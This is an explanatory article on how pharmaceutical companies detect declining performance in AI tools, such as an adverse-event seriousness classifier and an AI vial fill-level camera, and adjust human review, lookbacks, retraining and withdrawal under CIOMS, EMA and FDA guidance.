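# Adjusting human review when AI output gets worse in regulated pharmaceutical work

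## How AI output is checked in regulated drug work, and why it gets worse

Drug companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort reports of side effects, inspect products in the factory and draft documents for regulators. People check some or all of the output. How much they need to check depends on how often the software makes mistakes. A tool that worked well when the company approved it can do worse a year later, sometimes with no change to the software. The company then has to notice the decline, decide whether to check more of the output or stop using the tool, and leave a record that an inspector can follow.

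### What the rules require of any process

GxP is the industry's shorthand for the "good practice" rules that govern making, testing and monitoring medicines. The x stands for the activity, as in good manufacturing practice (GMP) or good pharmacovigilance practice. Pharmacovigilance is the work of collecting and assessing reports of harm from medicines. Details vary by activity and country, but any GxP process needs an approved written procedure, evidence that it works, a record of what happened and a person accountable for it.

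The US factory rules show how this applies to computers. *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978, since amended), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit (quality unit). This unit has authority to approve or reject products and all procedures that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It also reviews production records to make sure staff have fully investigated any errors. Everyone who works on the product must have the education, training or experience for the task.

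A manufacturer may use computers in regulated drug work if it checks them routinely under a written programme and keeps the results. Staff must also check the system's inputs and outputs, and the "degree and frequency" of that checking depends on how complex and reliable the system is, so a system that has become less reliable needs more checking. Certain steps normally need one person to act and another to verify. Under the eCFR text, automated equipment may perform these steps if one person checks that it performed them properly.

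Safety reporting has its own rules, based on the same logic. The European Medicines Agency expects the company that holds a medicine's licence to validate any AI model it uses for this work (show by testing that the model does its job), monitor it and document how it performs. This summary comes from CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report by regulators, companies and academics working under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences in Geneva.

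### Where companies use AI now

The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists uses of AI that companies have raised with European regulators. For individual safety reports, these include extracting information, translating, writing case narratives and coding side effects into MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary. The list also includes automated visual inspection in manufacturing and, throughout a medicine's life cycle, generative AI that helps draft regulatory submissions and technical documents. The agency describes several of these as "used or explored", so the list is poor evidence of how widely companies use AI in routine work.

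In a survey by the analytics firm GlobalData, 34% of 157 pharmaceutical professionals said their organisations had function-specific AI in place and another 25% said theirs were piloting it, according to Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain*. RAPS's *Potential to performance* (2025) describes a survey in which regulatory affairs departments were investing in tools that included drafting assistance.

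Safety reporting has the longest public history. Regulators began using simple statistical rules to triage large collections of reports in the late 1990s, and some organisations have used machine learning to find duplicate reports since at least the 2010s. The surge in reports during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns then pushed well-resourced agencies and companies to automate further, according to the page for CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*. Much less is public about the companies' own systems. CIOMS suggests that these may rely largely on vendors' software with no public description, which probably helps explain why there are so few accounts of tools getting worse in use.

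### Who checks, and how much

CIOMS takes three labels for human involvement from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI, and all three can apply to the same tool. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. For example, the software proposes a code for a side effect, and a safety specialist accepts or changes it. With a human on the loop, people help design the software and monitor it while it runs by itself. A human in command decides whether, when and how the organisation uses the tool.

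CIOMS warns that sources draw the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently, and its own chapters are inconsistent. The chapter on oversight puts quality checks of a running system under "on the loop", while the chapter on risk treatment treats full human quality control as an "in the loop" measure. For a team whose tool is getting worse, the share of output that somebody checks is more useful to know than the label. Under full review, a qualified person checks every AI output before anyone uses it. Under sampled review, that person checks only a chosen share, and errors outside the sample go uncaught.

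CIOMS expects a cautious team to start with a high proportion of human review and to reduce the number, frequency or depth of checks as evidence of good performance accumulates. Tightened review is a planned increase in these checks. Even full review does not guarantee accurate output, because reviewers also make mistakes.

### Recall and precision

Suppose that a tool reads 10,000 safety reports and flags the ones that concern a pregnancy. The counts below are illustrative.

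| | Tool flags the report | Tool does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns a pregnancy | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant reports that the tool finds, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The other 20 are misses. Precision is the share of flagged reports that the tool flagged correctly, here 180 of 278, or about 65%. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 reports that the tool sorted correctly, here 98.8%. Accuracy is close to useless in this case because a tool that never flagged anything would score 98%.

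A team can usually trade recall against precision by moving the decision threshold, the score above which the tool flags a report. The right threshold depends on the consequences of each type of error. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss may delay the discovery that a medicine is harming people.

Changes in precision are also easier for a team to see than changes in recall. Reviewers who check every flagged report learn the precision as they work, but they never see the misses, which are all among the unflagged reports. Finding misses requires sampling those reports, and few of them are misses. In the example, a reviewer who reads 200 unflagged reports at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding no misses. If recall dropped to 70%, the misses would triple to 60, but the same reviewer would still have about a 29% chance of finding none, so a clean sample of that size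 is weak reassurance.

### Why output gets worse

A real decline in AI output quality can start with a change in the data the model receives, in how those data relate to the right answer, in the model, or in the people and systems around it. The first two kinds of change, when they happen over time, are usually called drift.

Inputs change easily in safety work. Most reports are voluntary, and CIOMS notes that reporting practices vary over time, between organisations and between types of reporter. A company may also extend the tool's use, for example from medicines to vaccines, which CIOMS says could require a different model design and not just retraining. In a factory, glass from a new supplier might similarly change the images an inspection camera takes.

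Sometimes the reports stay the same but the correct answers change, because the publisher of a medical terminology revises it, a regulator updates a rule, or a company changes its own convention for coding an event. The tool's output doesn't change to match, so some of it is now wrong. This decline is easy to overlook because the answers used to test the tool can also be out of date. Teams often retest a tool on a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs with agreed correct answers, and the tool will keep passing if nobody revises those answers.

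Changes to the model itself include retraining, a vendor's new version, a different threshold and, for a language model, a reworded prompt. A static model's parameters stay fixed during use unless someone changes them, while a dynamic model keeps learning from incoming data and can shift without anyone deciding to change it. Retraining carries some risk even on identical data, because the process can involve chance and produce different parameters. CIOMS therefore suggests keeping known pairs of inputs and outputs to check after every change. This check is harder for generative language models, which typically give varying answers to the same prompt even when the model has not changed. Because one different answer proves little, a team has to repeat the test to see how much the output normally varies.

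More errors can reach the safety database even when the model performs exactly as before, because the systems that supply its data or the people who check its output can change. An upstream database may start sending dates in a new format, or experienced reviewers may leave. Reviewers who have seen a tool be right for months may also begin to accept its output without much thought, a habit known as automation bias. People are worse at catching very rare errors than frequent ones.

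These causes need to be told apart because they have different remedies. Retraining the model, for example, won't make reviewers more attentive. If the model is static, the team can start by rescoring it on the reference set. If the score against the old answers has dropped, the model, its settings or the surrounding software has changed. If the score drops only after specialists update the answers, the correct answers have changed. If the score holds against both the old and updated answers while errors in live work rise, the cause is more likely to be new kinds of input or the reviewers.

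### When the tool has not changed but the figures have

Precision can collapse simply because the target has become rarer. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out the relation:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all items that are real targets, r is recall, and f is the share of non-targets that the tool wrongly flags. In the pregnancy example, p is 2%, r is 90% and f is 1%, which gives the 65% precision above. If pregnancies fall to 0.5% of reports while r and f stay the same, precision drops to 31%. Recall is still 90%, and misses per 10,000 reports fall from 20 to 5, but a manager who watched only precision would think that the tool had broken.

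The same arithmetic can make a tool seem to get worse on its first day of use. Developers often add extra targets to a test set because a random sample would contain too few to measure performance. If half of the test reports concerned pregnancy, this tool would show 99% precision in testing and 65% in live use. CIOMS warns about such inflated estimates and cites Noren, Meldau and Ellenius's *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (2025) for details. It gives duplicate detection as an extreme example. If 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, a randomly chosen pair of reports has a 1 in 10 million chance of being duplicates.

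Stricter reviewers have a similar effect. CIOMS points out that organisations differ on how sure a reviewer must be before calling two reports duplicates, and that several MedDRA terms may be acceptable for one phrase in a report. A new guideline or team lead can therefore raise the error count even when output quality hasn't changed. To check for this, a team can give today's reviewers a batch of last year's outputs, without the earlier verdicts, and see whether they reject more than the earlier reviewers did.

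Overall accuracy can also fall because the work gets harder. For example, a tool might handle 95% of simple reports correctly and 80% of complex ones. If complex reports grow from a fifth of the work to half, overall accuracy falls from 92% to 87.5%, although the tool is as good as ever on each kind. Counting the two kinds separately shows this. But errors have still risen from 80 to 125 in every 1,000 reports, so the team may well need to check more of them, even though the tool hasn't got worse. The opposite can also happen, when lenient reviewers or an easy month hide a real decline in the tool.

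### Three questions for each case

Any decline raises three questions: how the team detects it, what forces a response, and what the team records. The team may detect it through a sample, a retest on the reference set, a complaint, or luck. A trigger is a result fixed in advance that obliges the team to change the review or stop using the tool. Without one, it is easy to explain away each bad week. Withdrawal means stopping use of the tool, temporarily or permanently, and returning to another process. The records include any lookback (a recheck of outputs accepted before anyone noticed the problem) and the formal reports of the deviation from normal and of its correction. Companies have published few real declines, so many of the available answers come from examples that regulators and expert groups devised. Those examples can show how a trigger would work, but they are not evidence of how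 often tools fail.

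## An adverse-event classifier that starts to miss serious cases

The CIOMS report on AI in pharmacovigilance, published on 4 December 2025, gives the example of a company that uses an algorithm to sort incoming safety reports into serious and non-serious. The algorithm starts to label some serious cases as non-serious. CIOMS suggests that people review every case labelled non-serious until the team has understood and fixed the problem. The example gives no company name or figures, so the volumes, error rates and reading times below are illustrative.

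European regulators are looking at similar tools for their own work. In notes from a February meeting with industry, the European Medicines Agency listed "triaging serious reports" among the emerging uses of AI across its network (EMA, 2026).

### What "serious" means and when the clock starts

"Serious" is a legal category that depends mainly on what happened to the patient. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the US rule for approved drugs, defines an event as serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a new or longer hospital stay, persistent or significant disability, or a birth defect. An event can also count as serious if, in medical judgement, it endangers the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. Examples include convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay and an allergic narrowing of the airways that needs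 intensive treatment at home.

"Serious" in this sense differs from "severe" in everyday use. A severe headache that passes by evening is usually non-serious, while a mild-sounding reaction that keeps someone in hospital overnight is serious. Reports of deaths and hospital stays tend to contain plain words such as "died" or "admitted". Events that qualify as serious on medical judgement may contain no such words, so they will probably be harder for a classifier to detect.

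The classifier's label helps set the reporting deadline. A company must report any serious and unexpected event to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. An event is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific version. Death of liver tissue, for example, is unexpected if the labelling mentions only hepatitis. Most other reports go to the FDA in periodic batches, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annually.

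The 15-day reporting period starts before the tool reads the report. If the tool labels a report non-serious on day 1 and a reviewer finds the mistake on day 20, the company is five days late. If nobody finds it, the case may wait for the next periodic report. An annual report is due within 60 days of the anniversary of the drug's approval, so a case that arrives just after one anniversary could take about 14 months to reach the FDA. A foreign case wrongly labeled non-serious might never reach the FDA, because the 15-day requirement covers events abroad but the periodic reports leave out foreign marketing experience.

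In clinical trials of unapproved drugs, the 15 days start instead when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting, according to the eCFR. A wrong label would therefore delay the start of the 15 days, which is no better for patients.

### Where the misses go

Suppose the company receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 3,000 are serious. The tool wrongly flags 5% of the 7,000 non-serious reports. The table compares a normal month with one in which recall has fallen from 98% to 92%.

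| | Recall 98% | Recall 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports found | 2,940 | 2,760 |
| Serious reports missed | 60 | 240 |
| Non-serious reports wrongly flagged | 350 | 350 |
| Size of the "serious" pile | 3,290 | 3,110 |
| Precision | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| Size of the "non-serious" pile | 6,710 | 6,890 |
| Misses as a share of that pile | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.9% | 94.1% |

The classifier now misses four times as many serious cases, but the specialists who review the cases it flags as serious would hardly notice. They receive about 5% fewer cases, which could easily be normal variation, and the share of false alarms has barely changed. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide here, as it has dropped by less than two points. For rare laboratory errors, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends directly measuring false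 negatives, false alerts and the resulting manual workload.

All 240 misses are among the reports classified as non-serious, so the team has to sample those reports to find them, as in the pregnancy example. A few misses will come to light in other ways, such as when a doctor calls with more information or a partner company notices a mismatch with its own records. But these discoveries depend on luck, and many will come after the deadline.

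A missed serious case breaks the 15-day rule only if the event is also unexpected. If a fifth of serious reports involve unexpected events, the number of 15-day reports at risk rises from 12 to 48 a month.

A team could also run an independent model alongside the main one, which CIOMS mentions as an option. Reviewers would read the reports on which the models disagree, and would probably find more missed serious cases per hour than by reading a random sample. But both models can fail on the same reports, for instance when a faulty feed cuts off the end of every narrative. The team would therefore still need some random sampling.

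### Choosing a trigger

CIOMS expects teams to set performance indicators and acceptance criteria in advance, taking human performance into account, but it doesn't specify the numbers. One simple design is to have a qualified person read a random sample each month of the reports the tool marked non-serious, with a set number of misses triggering a response. The reviewer should judge each report on the information the tool had, so a hospital admission that happened after the first report arrived doesn't count as a miss.

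The chance of finding exactly k misses in a sample of n reports is approximately:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Suppose reviewers sample 100 cases from the pile and the trigger is three or more misses. In a normal month, misses make up 0.9% of the pile, and the chances of finding zero, one or two in the sample are about 41%, 37% and 16%. That leaves a 6% chance of a false alarm. After the decline, misses make up 3.5% of the pile and the same three chances are about 3%, 10% and 19%, so the trigger has a 68% chance of catching the problem.

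| Trigger | False alarm in a normal month | At least one false alarm in a normal year | Detection in a month at 92% recall | Reading time at 5 minutes a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses in 100 | 6% | 53% | 68% | 8 hours |
| 7 or more misses in 300 | 2% | 21% | 90% | 25 hours |

The larger sample is better on both counts and takes about 17 more hours a month. With the smaller one, the team would have a slightly more than 50% chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if the tool stayed stable. People who have investigated a few false alarms may start to dismiss a real one.

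Neither trigger is good at detecting a modest decline. If recall falls only to 96%, misses double to 120 a month, but the 300-report sample has just a 28% chance of setting off the trigger in any month. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss. If reviewers recognise only 80% of them, the smaller sample's chance of detecting the fall to 92% drops from 68% to about 53%.

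Sampling also does little to correct errors. A sample of 300 would contain about 10 of the 240 misses, leaving about 230 among the unread reports. If the team reads the whole sample at the end of the month, some of the cases it finds will already be late. Reading about 75 reports a week takes the same time and gives the team earlier warning, provided the rule for adding up the weekly results is also fixed in advance.

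A random sample of all reports classified as non-serious can be a poor way to find a problem that affects only one source. Suppose a tenth of the reports come from one partner, with the usual mix of serious and non-serious cases. If recall on those reports falls to 38% and stays at 98% elsewhere, overall recall is again 92%, but missed serious cases now make up about 22% of that partner's non-serious pile. Checking a sample of 20 from that pile, and raising an alarm at two or more misses, would detect the problem 95% of the time and give a false alarm in about 1.4% of normal months.

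But the team doesn't know in advance which source will go wrong, and sampling 20 reports from each of ten equal sources would produce at least one false alarm in about 13% of normal months. That may be acceptable if the first response to an alarm is only to read more reports from that source.

### When the original test was too easy

If the trigger goes off soon after launch, the tool may never have been as good as the company thought. Extra targets in the test set can inflate its precision, as in the pregnancy example. Noren and colleagues also warn about test sets with too few difficult targets. These inflate recall, which is the more dangerous mistake here.

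For example, a developer might collect serious cases for a test by searching old reports for words such as "died" and "hospital". Suppose 80% of serious reports contain such words, and the tool finds 99% of those reports but only 70% of the rest. The test would show recall of 99%, but real recall would be 93% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70%), so the first month of live use would look like a sudden decline. CIOMS gives the same warning about using rules of thumb to add targets to a test set, although it doesn't rule out the practice if teams acknowledge and assess the effect.

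Test results can change a great deal when the testing is realistic. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes the RARE25 challenge, which compared AI systems for spotting early cancer in people with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. The organisers used a large test set in which cancers were about as rare as in routine surveillance. At the settings needed for very high recall, fewer than 4% of each team's flags were correct. Serious cases in this illustration are much more common than cancers were in that test set, so false alarms are less of a problem. The result is more relevant to tools that look for rare targets such as duplicate reports.

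CIOMS advises starting with heavy human review and relaxing it as evidence supports doing so, which gives the team a baseline from real work. If people read all 10,000 reports in the first month, they will learn how the tool did on about 3,000 serious cases. An observed recall of 98% would then be accurate to within about half a percentage point, making it a reliable baseline for later samples. A company that starts with small samples can compare them only with the developer's test.

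### Tightened review and what it costs

Once the trigger is met, CIOMS's remedy in this example is to review every case classified as non-serious. Specialists normally handle the flagged cases already, so all cases then get human review. At five minutes each, reading 6,890 reports takes about 574 hours a month, which is work for about four full-time reviewers if each has 140 hours a month for the task.

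The reviewers would read about 29 reports, taking 2.4 hours, for each missed serious case they found. When recall was 98%, they would have had to read 112 reports, taking 9.3 hours. Full review therefore finds more missed cases per hour as the tool gets worse, which is a reasonable argument for reading samples in normal months and everything after a decline.

The team may be able to reduce the review workload once it knows more. If the problem comes only from the partner in the earlier example, the team would have to read about 850 of that partner's reports classified as non-serious, which would take about 71 hours. But finding one bad source doesn't show that the others are unaffected, so the team needs separate evidence of that before it stops reading their reports.

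Lowering the decision threshold is another stopgap. Suppose that a lower threshold restores recall to 98% but doubles the share of non-serious reports that the tool wrongly flags, from 5% to 10%. The serious pile would grow from 3,110 to 3,640, adding about 44 hours of reading a month. That is far less time than full review would take, but lowering the threshold works only if the missed cases score just below the old one. It would not help with a report whose description of the hospital stay never reached the tool.

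People can also handle only a limited number of false alarms well. In Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Niklas Norén, a member of the CIOMS group and head of research at Uppsala Monitoring Centre, said that a simple tool for finding duplicates may catch nearly all of them but also flag so many other reports that reviewers "may well grow numb to the real duplicates". He said this had happened in the past. In those cases, reviewers missed real duplicates that the software had flagged, which lowered the team's overall recall.

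Reading the individual misses can help the team choose between these options. Noren and colleagues propose examining single cases in a structured way to complement the statistics, and CIOMS also recommends looking closely at errors. CIOMS gives the example of a tool that removes people's names from reports. Failing to remove a full name after "Mr" is an obvious error, but "AF" is harder to judge because it could be someone's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation. Similarly, if the seriousness tool misses a report that says "the patient died", something basic may have broken. If the misses are all cases on which doctors would disagree, the team should check whether its reviewers have changed their standard.

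CIOMS's general advice is to continue the extra review indefinitely or until performance is back within the acceptance criteria, but in its seriousness example the review continues until the team understands and has addressed the issue. If the problem partner sends few reports in August, the overall figures may recover while the fault remains, and the misses will return in September. It is safer to require both acceptable results and a known, corrected cause before ending the extra review.

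### How far back to look

Tightened review deals with new reports, but the company may have already accepted some serious cases as non-serious. CIOMS describes checking "a sample or the totality" of past outputs and then making corrections, but doesn't specify in that passage how far back to go.

If the decline has a clear cause with a known date, such as a software update or a new source of reports, the lookback can start on that date. The team should also sample reports from just before it, in case the suspected cause is wrong. If there is no such date, the team has to use its earlier samples to decide where the lookback should start.

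At 92% recall, the 100-report sample misses the decline 32% of the time in one month, about 10% of the time two months in a row, and about 1% of the time four months in a row. To be reasonably sure of covering the whole decline, the team would therefore recheck the month in which the trigger went off and the three months before it. The 300-report sample misses the decline only 10% of the time in one month and 1% of the time two months in a row, so the team could recheck just the month of the trigger and the one before.

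At 6,890 reports a month, the four-month lookback takes about 2,300 hours and the two-month lookback about 1,150. The larger sample takes an extra 17 hours a month, so the time saved on lookbacks alone would exceed the extra sampling time if a decline happened more often than about once every six years. The calculation assumes a sudden drop from 98% to 92%. If the tool got worse gradually, early samples would be even less likely to reveal it, and the safest starting point for the lookback may be the last period of full review.

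The team should read the newest reports first, because the company may still meet the reporting deadline for any it received in the past 15 days. Searching the older reports for words such as "hospital" can identify likely serious cases to read next. The team should still read the rest, since the tool may have missed other serious cases because they lack those words.

A specialist then has to reassess each case and decide whether the event was also unexpected. If it was, the company should submit a report immediately. The FDA can see the delay because each report must include the date the company received the information. The company also needs its own record of what caused the delay. The original material should still be available, because eCFR requires companies to keep records of all adverse events known to them, including raw data, for 10 years. If a company fails to keep these records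 or make the required reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

Finding the missed cases can also change conclusions about a medicine. If the company had counted 40 serious liver reports and the lookback finds six more, any analysis that used the old count needs to be rechecked.

### Retraining or withdrawing the tool

CIOMS suggests retraining the model on recent or difficult examples. Full review supplies these, because each miss that a reviewer corrects becomes a new example labeled by a person. The team should keep some of these cases out of training and use them as a separate test set, since CIOMS recommends testing a model on data that played no direct part in its development. Otherwise the retrained model might score well only because it was trained on the same cases.

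The team also needs to remeasure precision after retraining. The flags already checked show how often the old model was right, but the new model may flag different reports. CIOMS recommends focusing human checks on whatever has changed in the tool. If the company retrained its tool to recognise convulsions, for example, reviewers should read extra reports of convulsions as well as a random sample.

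A company can plan some of this before anything goes wrong. CIOMS suggests that regulators' principles for medical devices that use machine learning might also suit pharmacovigilance. Under those principles, a "predetermined change control plan" describes the changes a developer expects to make, how it will build and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. A safety team could use such a plan to agree on a retraining method and pass mark in advance, rather than argue over them during a backlog.

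Withdrawing the tool, which CIOMS calls decommissioning, makes sense when the other remedies cost too much or do too little. In the illustration, sorting all 10,000 reports by hand would take about six reviewers a total of 833 hours a month. Keeping the tool and reading every report it labels non-serious takes 574 hours. The tool therefore saves at most 259 hours a month during full review, before the cost of the software and its upkeep. That saving may justify keeping the tool for two months while the team repairs it, but it is a weak reason to keep a tool that nobody knows how to fix.

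Norén argues for comparing AI's error rate with that of people in real working conditions, where they get hungry, bored and distracted. A tool that finds 92% of serious cases is worse than the manual process it replaced if the company's staff find 95% without help, but if they find 90%, withdrawing the tool could increase the number of misses. A company can make this comparison only if it has measured its own staff's error rate, ideally before introducing the tool.

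### Keeping the work going

CIOMS wants companies to include AI tools, especially those in critical safety processes, in their business continuity plans, which set out how they will meet their safety and legal duties when something fails. CIOMS explicitly includes a decline in performance as well as a complete failure. A decline is harder to notice because the work keeps moving instead of piling up, so the company may not realise that it needs its backup.

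For this classifier, the plan has to provide about four trained reviewers for full review or six for fully manual sorting, plus people for the lookback. A two-month lookback is about eight person-months of work, so finishing it in one month would take eight reviewers in addition to the four handling new reports. Having staff sort a day's reports without the tool once a year would show whether the plan is realistic.

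CIOMS expects automation to make the pharmacovigilance workforce smaller and less experienced, so the specialists who used to sort reports by hand may have left by the time the company needs them. A contract with an outside firm could help, but its staff would need training and access to the safety database beforehand, and a 15-day deadline leaves little time to arrange either.

CIOMS also recommends documenting the continuity plan together with the risk assessment, the test results and acceptance criteria, the conditions for increasing or reducing human checks, and the schedule for reviewing these documents. If the conditions are written down early, the person who has to ask for four extra reviewers can cite them.

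### Returning the tool to use

CIOMS says that a company may need documented acceptance criteria before it reintroduces a tool. Its examples are the known input-output pairs described earlier and measures against automation bias. It doesn't give a pass mark or a minimum trial period.

The known pairs are a sensible first check, but a tool can pass them and still fail on new reports. A parallel run gives better evidence: people review every report while the repaired tool sorts the same reports in the background, and nobody acts on its labels. One month gives the team about 3,000 serious cases with human answers. If the tool finds 98% of them, its true recall is very unlikely to be as low as 97%. The reviewers shouldn't see the new labels before making their own decisions, or they may defer to them.

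The team should also look separately at the cases that caused the problem. If recall fell to 38% on one partner's reports, the repaired tool has to do well on that partner's reports, whatever its overall score. After that, the company can put the tool back into use with a high level of human review and reduce the review again as evidence accumulates. The earlier record of good performance shouldn't count for much, because it comes from a version of the tool, or a set of conditions, that no longer exists.

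### European guidance is still in preparation

CIOMS's advice is not binding. In the slides *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, Durand (2025) described the then forthcoming report as a broad framework of best practices and "not a detailed technical guide". A public consultation on it had drawn more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations. The working group's members wrote in their own names, so their views are not necessarily those of the regulators and companies that employ them.

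The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is preparing its own guidance and has called the CIOMS report an important foundation for future rules. EMA's *PRAC workplan 2026* (2026) commits the agency's drug safety committee to providing expert input. The plan also includes revising the European guidance on collecting and submitting reports of suspected side effects, the work that a seriousness classifier supports.

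The AI guidance will be written as questions and answers, so that EMA can add more as new cases arise. According to notes of a 2 June meeting that EMA (2026) published, the agency launched a survey on the topics in May 2026 and expected to consult the public on a draft in spring 2027. Industry representatives asked for answers on performance monitoring, human oversight and what inspectors will expect. Regulators replied that these priorities fitted the survey well.

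Companies may still have to choose their own sample sizes and triggers. At the February meeting, regulators cautioned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context, and that companies remain responsible for compliance. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require the agency to produce AI guidance for several stages of a medicine's life, including monitoring after approval, and the questions and answers will contribute to that guidance.

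## An AI camera check on the fill level of vials

A safety team has to read reports it would otherwise skip to find out what a seriousness classifier misses. A drug factory often already has a suitable sample for checking an AI system, because staff test some units from every batch before release. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, gives a hypothetical example of this.

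"Drug B" is an injectable medicine in multi-dose vials. Its manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level in images of every vial. Staff also measure the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch as part of release testing. FDA gives no dimensions, batch sizes or error rates for Drug B, so those used below are illustrative.

### The guidance is still a draft

FDA had not finalised the guidance by late 2026. *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, FDA's list of the year's drug guidances, shows no final version up to 20 October. In June, FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still called the document a draft. Even a final version would only make recommendations, whereas Drug B's manufacturer must already follow the factory rules on checking a computer's output.

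FDA may issue more specific advice. *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), the February work plan of its drug centre, lists a draft on AI quality considerations in manufacturing. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the centre added to its plans guidance on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. Neither was on the October list, and the centre doesn't have to publish everything it plans.

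Staff changes make the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had raised questions about the agency's AI plans. Searches for newer documents should also include "super intelligence", the term the FDA now uses for AI under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

### How FDA rates the risk of a model

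FDA starts with the question the model helps answer, which here is whether the vials meet the specification for fill volume. The company then defines the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope in answering that question. The model's role is to detect from images whether the volume has deviated. Its scope is limited because the company also relies on the measured sample to decide whether to release a batch.

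Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. To assess it, the company separately rates model influence, which is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the seriousness of the harm a wrong decision could cause. It then combines the two ratings in a matrix.

For Drug B, FDA rates the consequence as high. Volume is a critical quality attribute, a property that must stay within limits for the product to be fit for use. A nurse may be unable to withdraw the labelled amount from an underfilled vial, or may have to combine vials for one dose. Extra sampling can't lower this rating, because the rating depends only on what happens if the answer is wrong, not on how the company uses the model.

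Because the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials, FDA rates the model's influence as low. Low influence and high consequence give a medium model risk. In FDA's other example, Drug A, an AI model alone decides which clinical trial participants can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. By the same reasoning, Drug B's rating would rise from medium to high if its manufacturer stopped measuring vials and relied on the AI alone.

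A third example falls between these two. *AI/ML* (Tian, 2026) rated a neural network that controls how a production line blends powders. A separate near-infrared sensor monitors the blend so that the line can divert bad material. The slides are by a member of FDA's drug quality office and give the speaker's own views.

| Example | Other evidence | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
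|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, monitoring after a dose | None | High | High | High |
| Powder blending | Near-infrared sensor | Medium | High | Medium |
| Drug B, fill volume | Measured sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are coarse. Low and medium influence both give a medium risk rating when the consequence is high, so a manufacturer could cut its sample considerably before the overall rating changed. FDA doesn't specify how many vials the manufacturer must measure for the model's influence to count as low.

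The low rating for influence also looks too lenient for some faults. Suppose 100 vials scattered through a batch of 20,000 are underfilled. A random sample of four vials has a 98% chance of missing all 100, and a sample of 16 has a 92% chance. The AI is almost the only check on scattered faults like these. The sample is much better at revealing a fault that affects the whole batch, such as a filling machine that delivers too little or an AI that reads every vial slightly too high.

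### Planning for changes after approval

FDA uses the term "life cycle maintenance" for the planned work of keeping a model fit for its context of use. The manufacturer chooses performance metrics, decides how often to check them and sets triggers for retesting the model. Models with higher model risk need closer oversight. The manufacturer should keep the detailed plan in the factory's quality system, where FDA can review it. If the model is specific to a product or process, a summary also goes into the application to market the drug.

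FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026), a set of ten principles developed with the European Medicines Agency, covers similar topics. The two agencies expect scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation, for instance to address data drift, and oversight in proportion to the risk. They also want companies to assess the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. In Drug B's factory, technicians might re-examine rejected vials and return some of them to the batch. A test of the camera and model alone wouldn't reveal that the technicians had begun to return too many.

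Factories already have a change management system, a procedure for assessing changes that could affect quality. FDA wants manufacturers to use it for changes to the model and for changes in manufacturing that might affect the model's performance. Manufacturing changes are easier to overlook, since a buyer who switches to a cheaper glass supplier may not know that the inspection model was trained on images of the old glass. Depending on the change and its effect, the company may have to repeat parts of the original assessment, including retraining and retesting.

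If a change to the model affects its performance, FDA expects the company to report it under the existing rules for changes to approved drugs. The type of report depends on how much the change affects the model's performance and the product's quality. For human drugs, the requirements range from getting approval before making a major change to listing a minor one in an annual report. A company can also propose in its marketing application how it will manage later changes, and agree with FDA on which ones it can make without a prior submission.

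If a static model performs worse because the vial glass has changed, the company may have no model change to report until it retrains the model, though it may need to report the new glass separately.

FDA doesn't suggest values for any of the metrics, checking intervals or triggers, and manufacturers have little published experience to draw on. Tian listed the need for published case studies on developing and validating models among the field's challenges. On a digital version of a production line, the blending controller settled at a new target in about 85 seconds, compared with 183 and 288 seconds for two conventional controllers. This result is encouraging for the design but doesn't show how the controller would perform after a year in a factory. Drug B's manufacturer would have to establish its own baseline.

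### Comparing live images with the training images

One way to detect trouble early is to check whether the camera's images still resemble those used to train the model. This needs no measured volumes, so the company can do it for every vial. The method has four steps:

1. Choose simple properties of an image that could affect the reading. Average brightness can reveal an ageing lamp, the position of the vial's base can reveal a camera that has moved, and the colour and thickness of the vial's edges can reveal different glass.
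2. Divide the training images into bands for each property, such as five brightness bands that each contain 20% of the images.
3. Count the share of live images in each band, for every batch or every week.
4. Combine the differences into one number and compare it with a limit fixed in advance.

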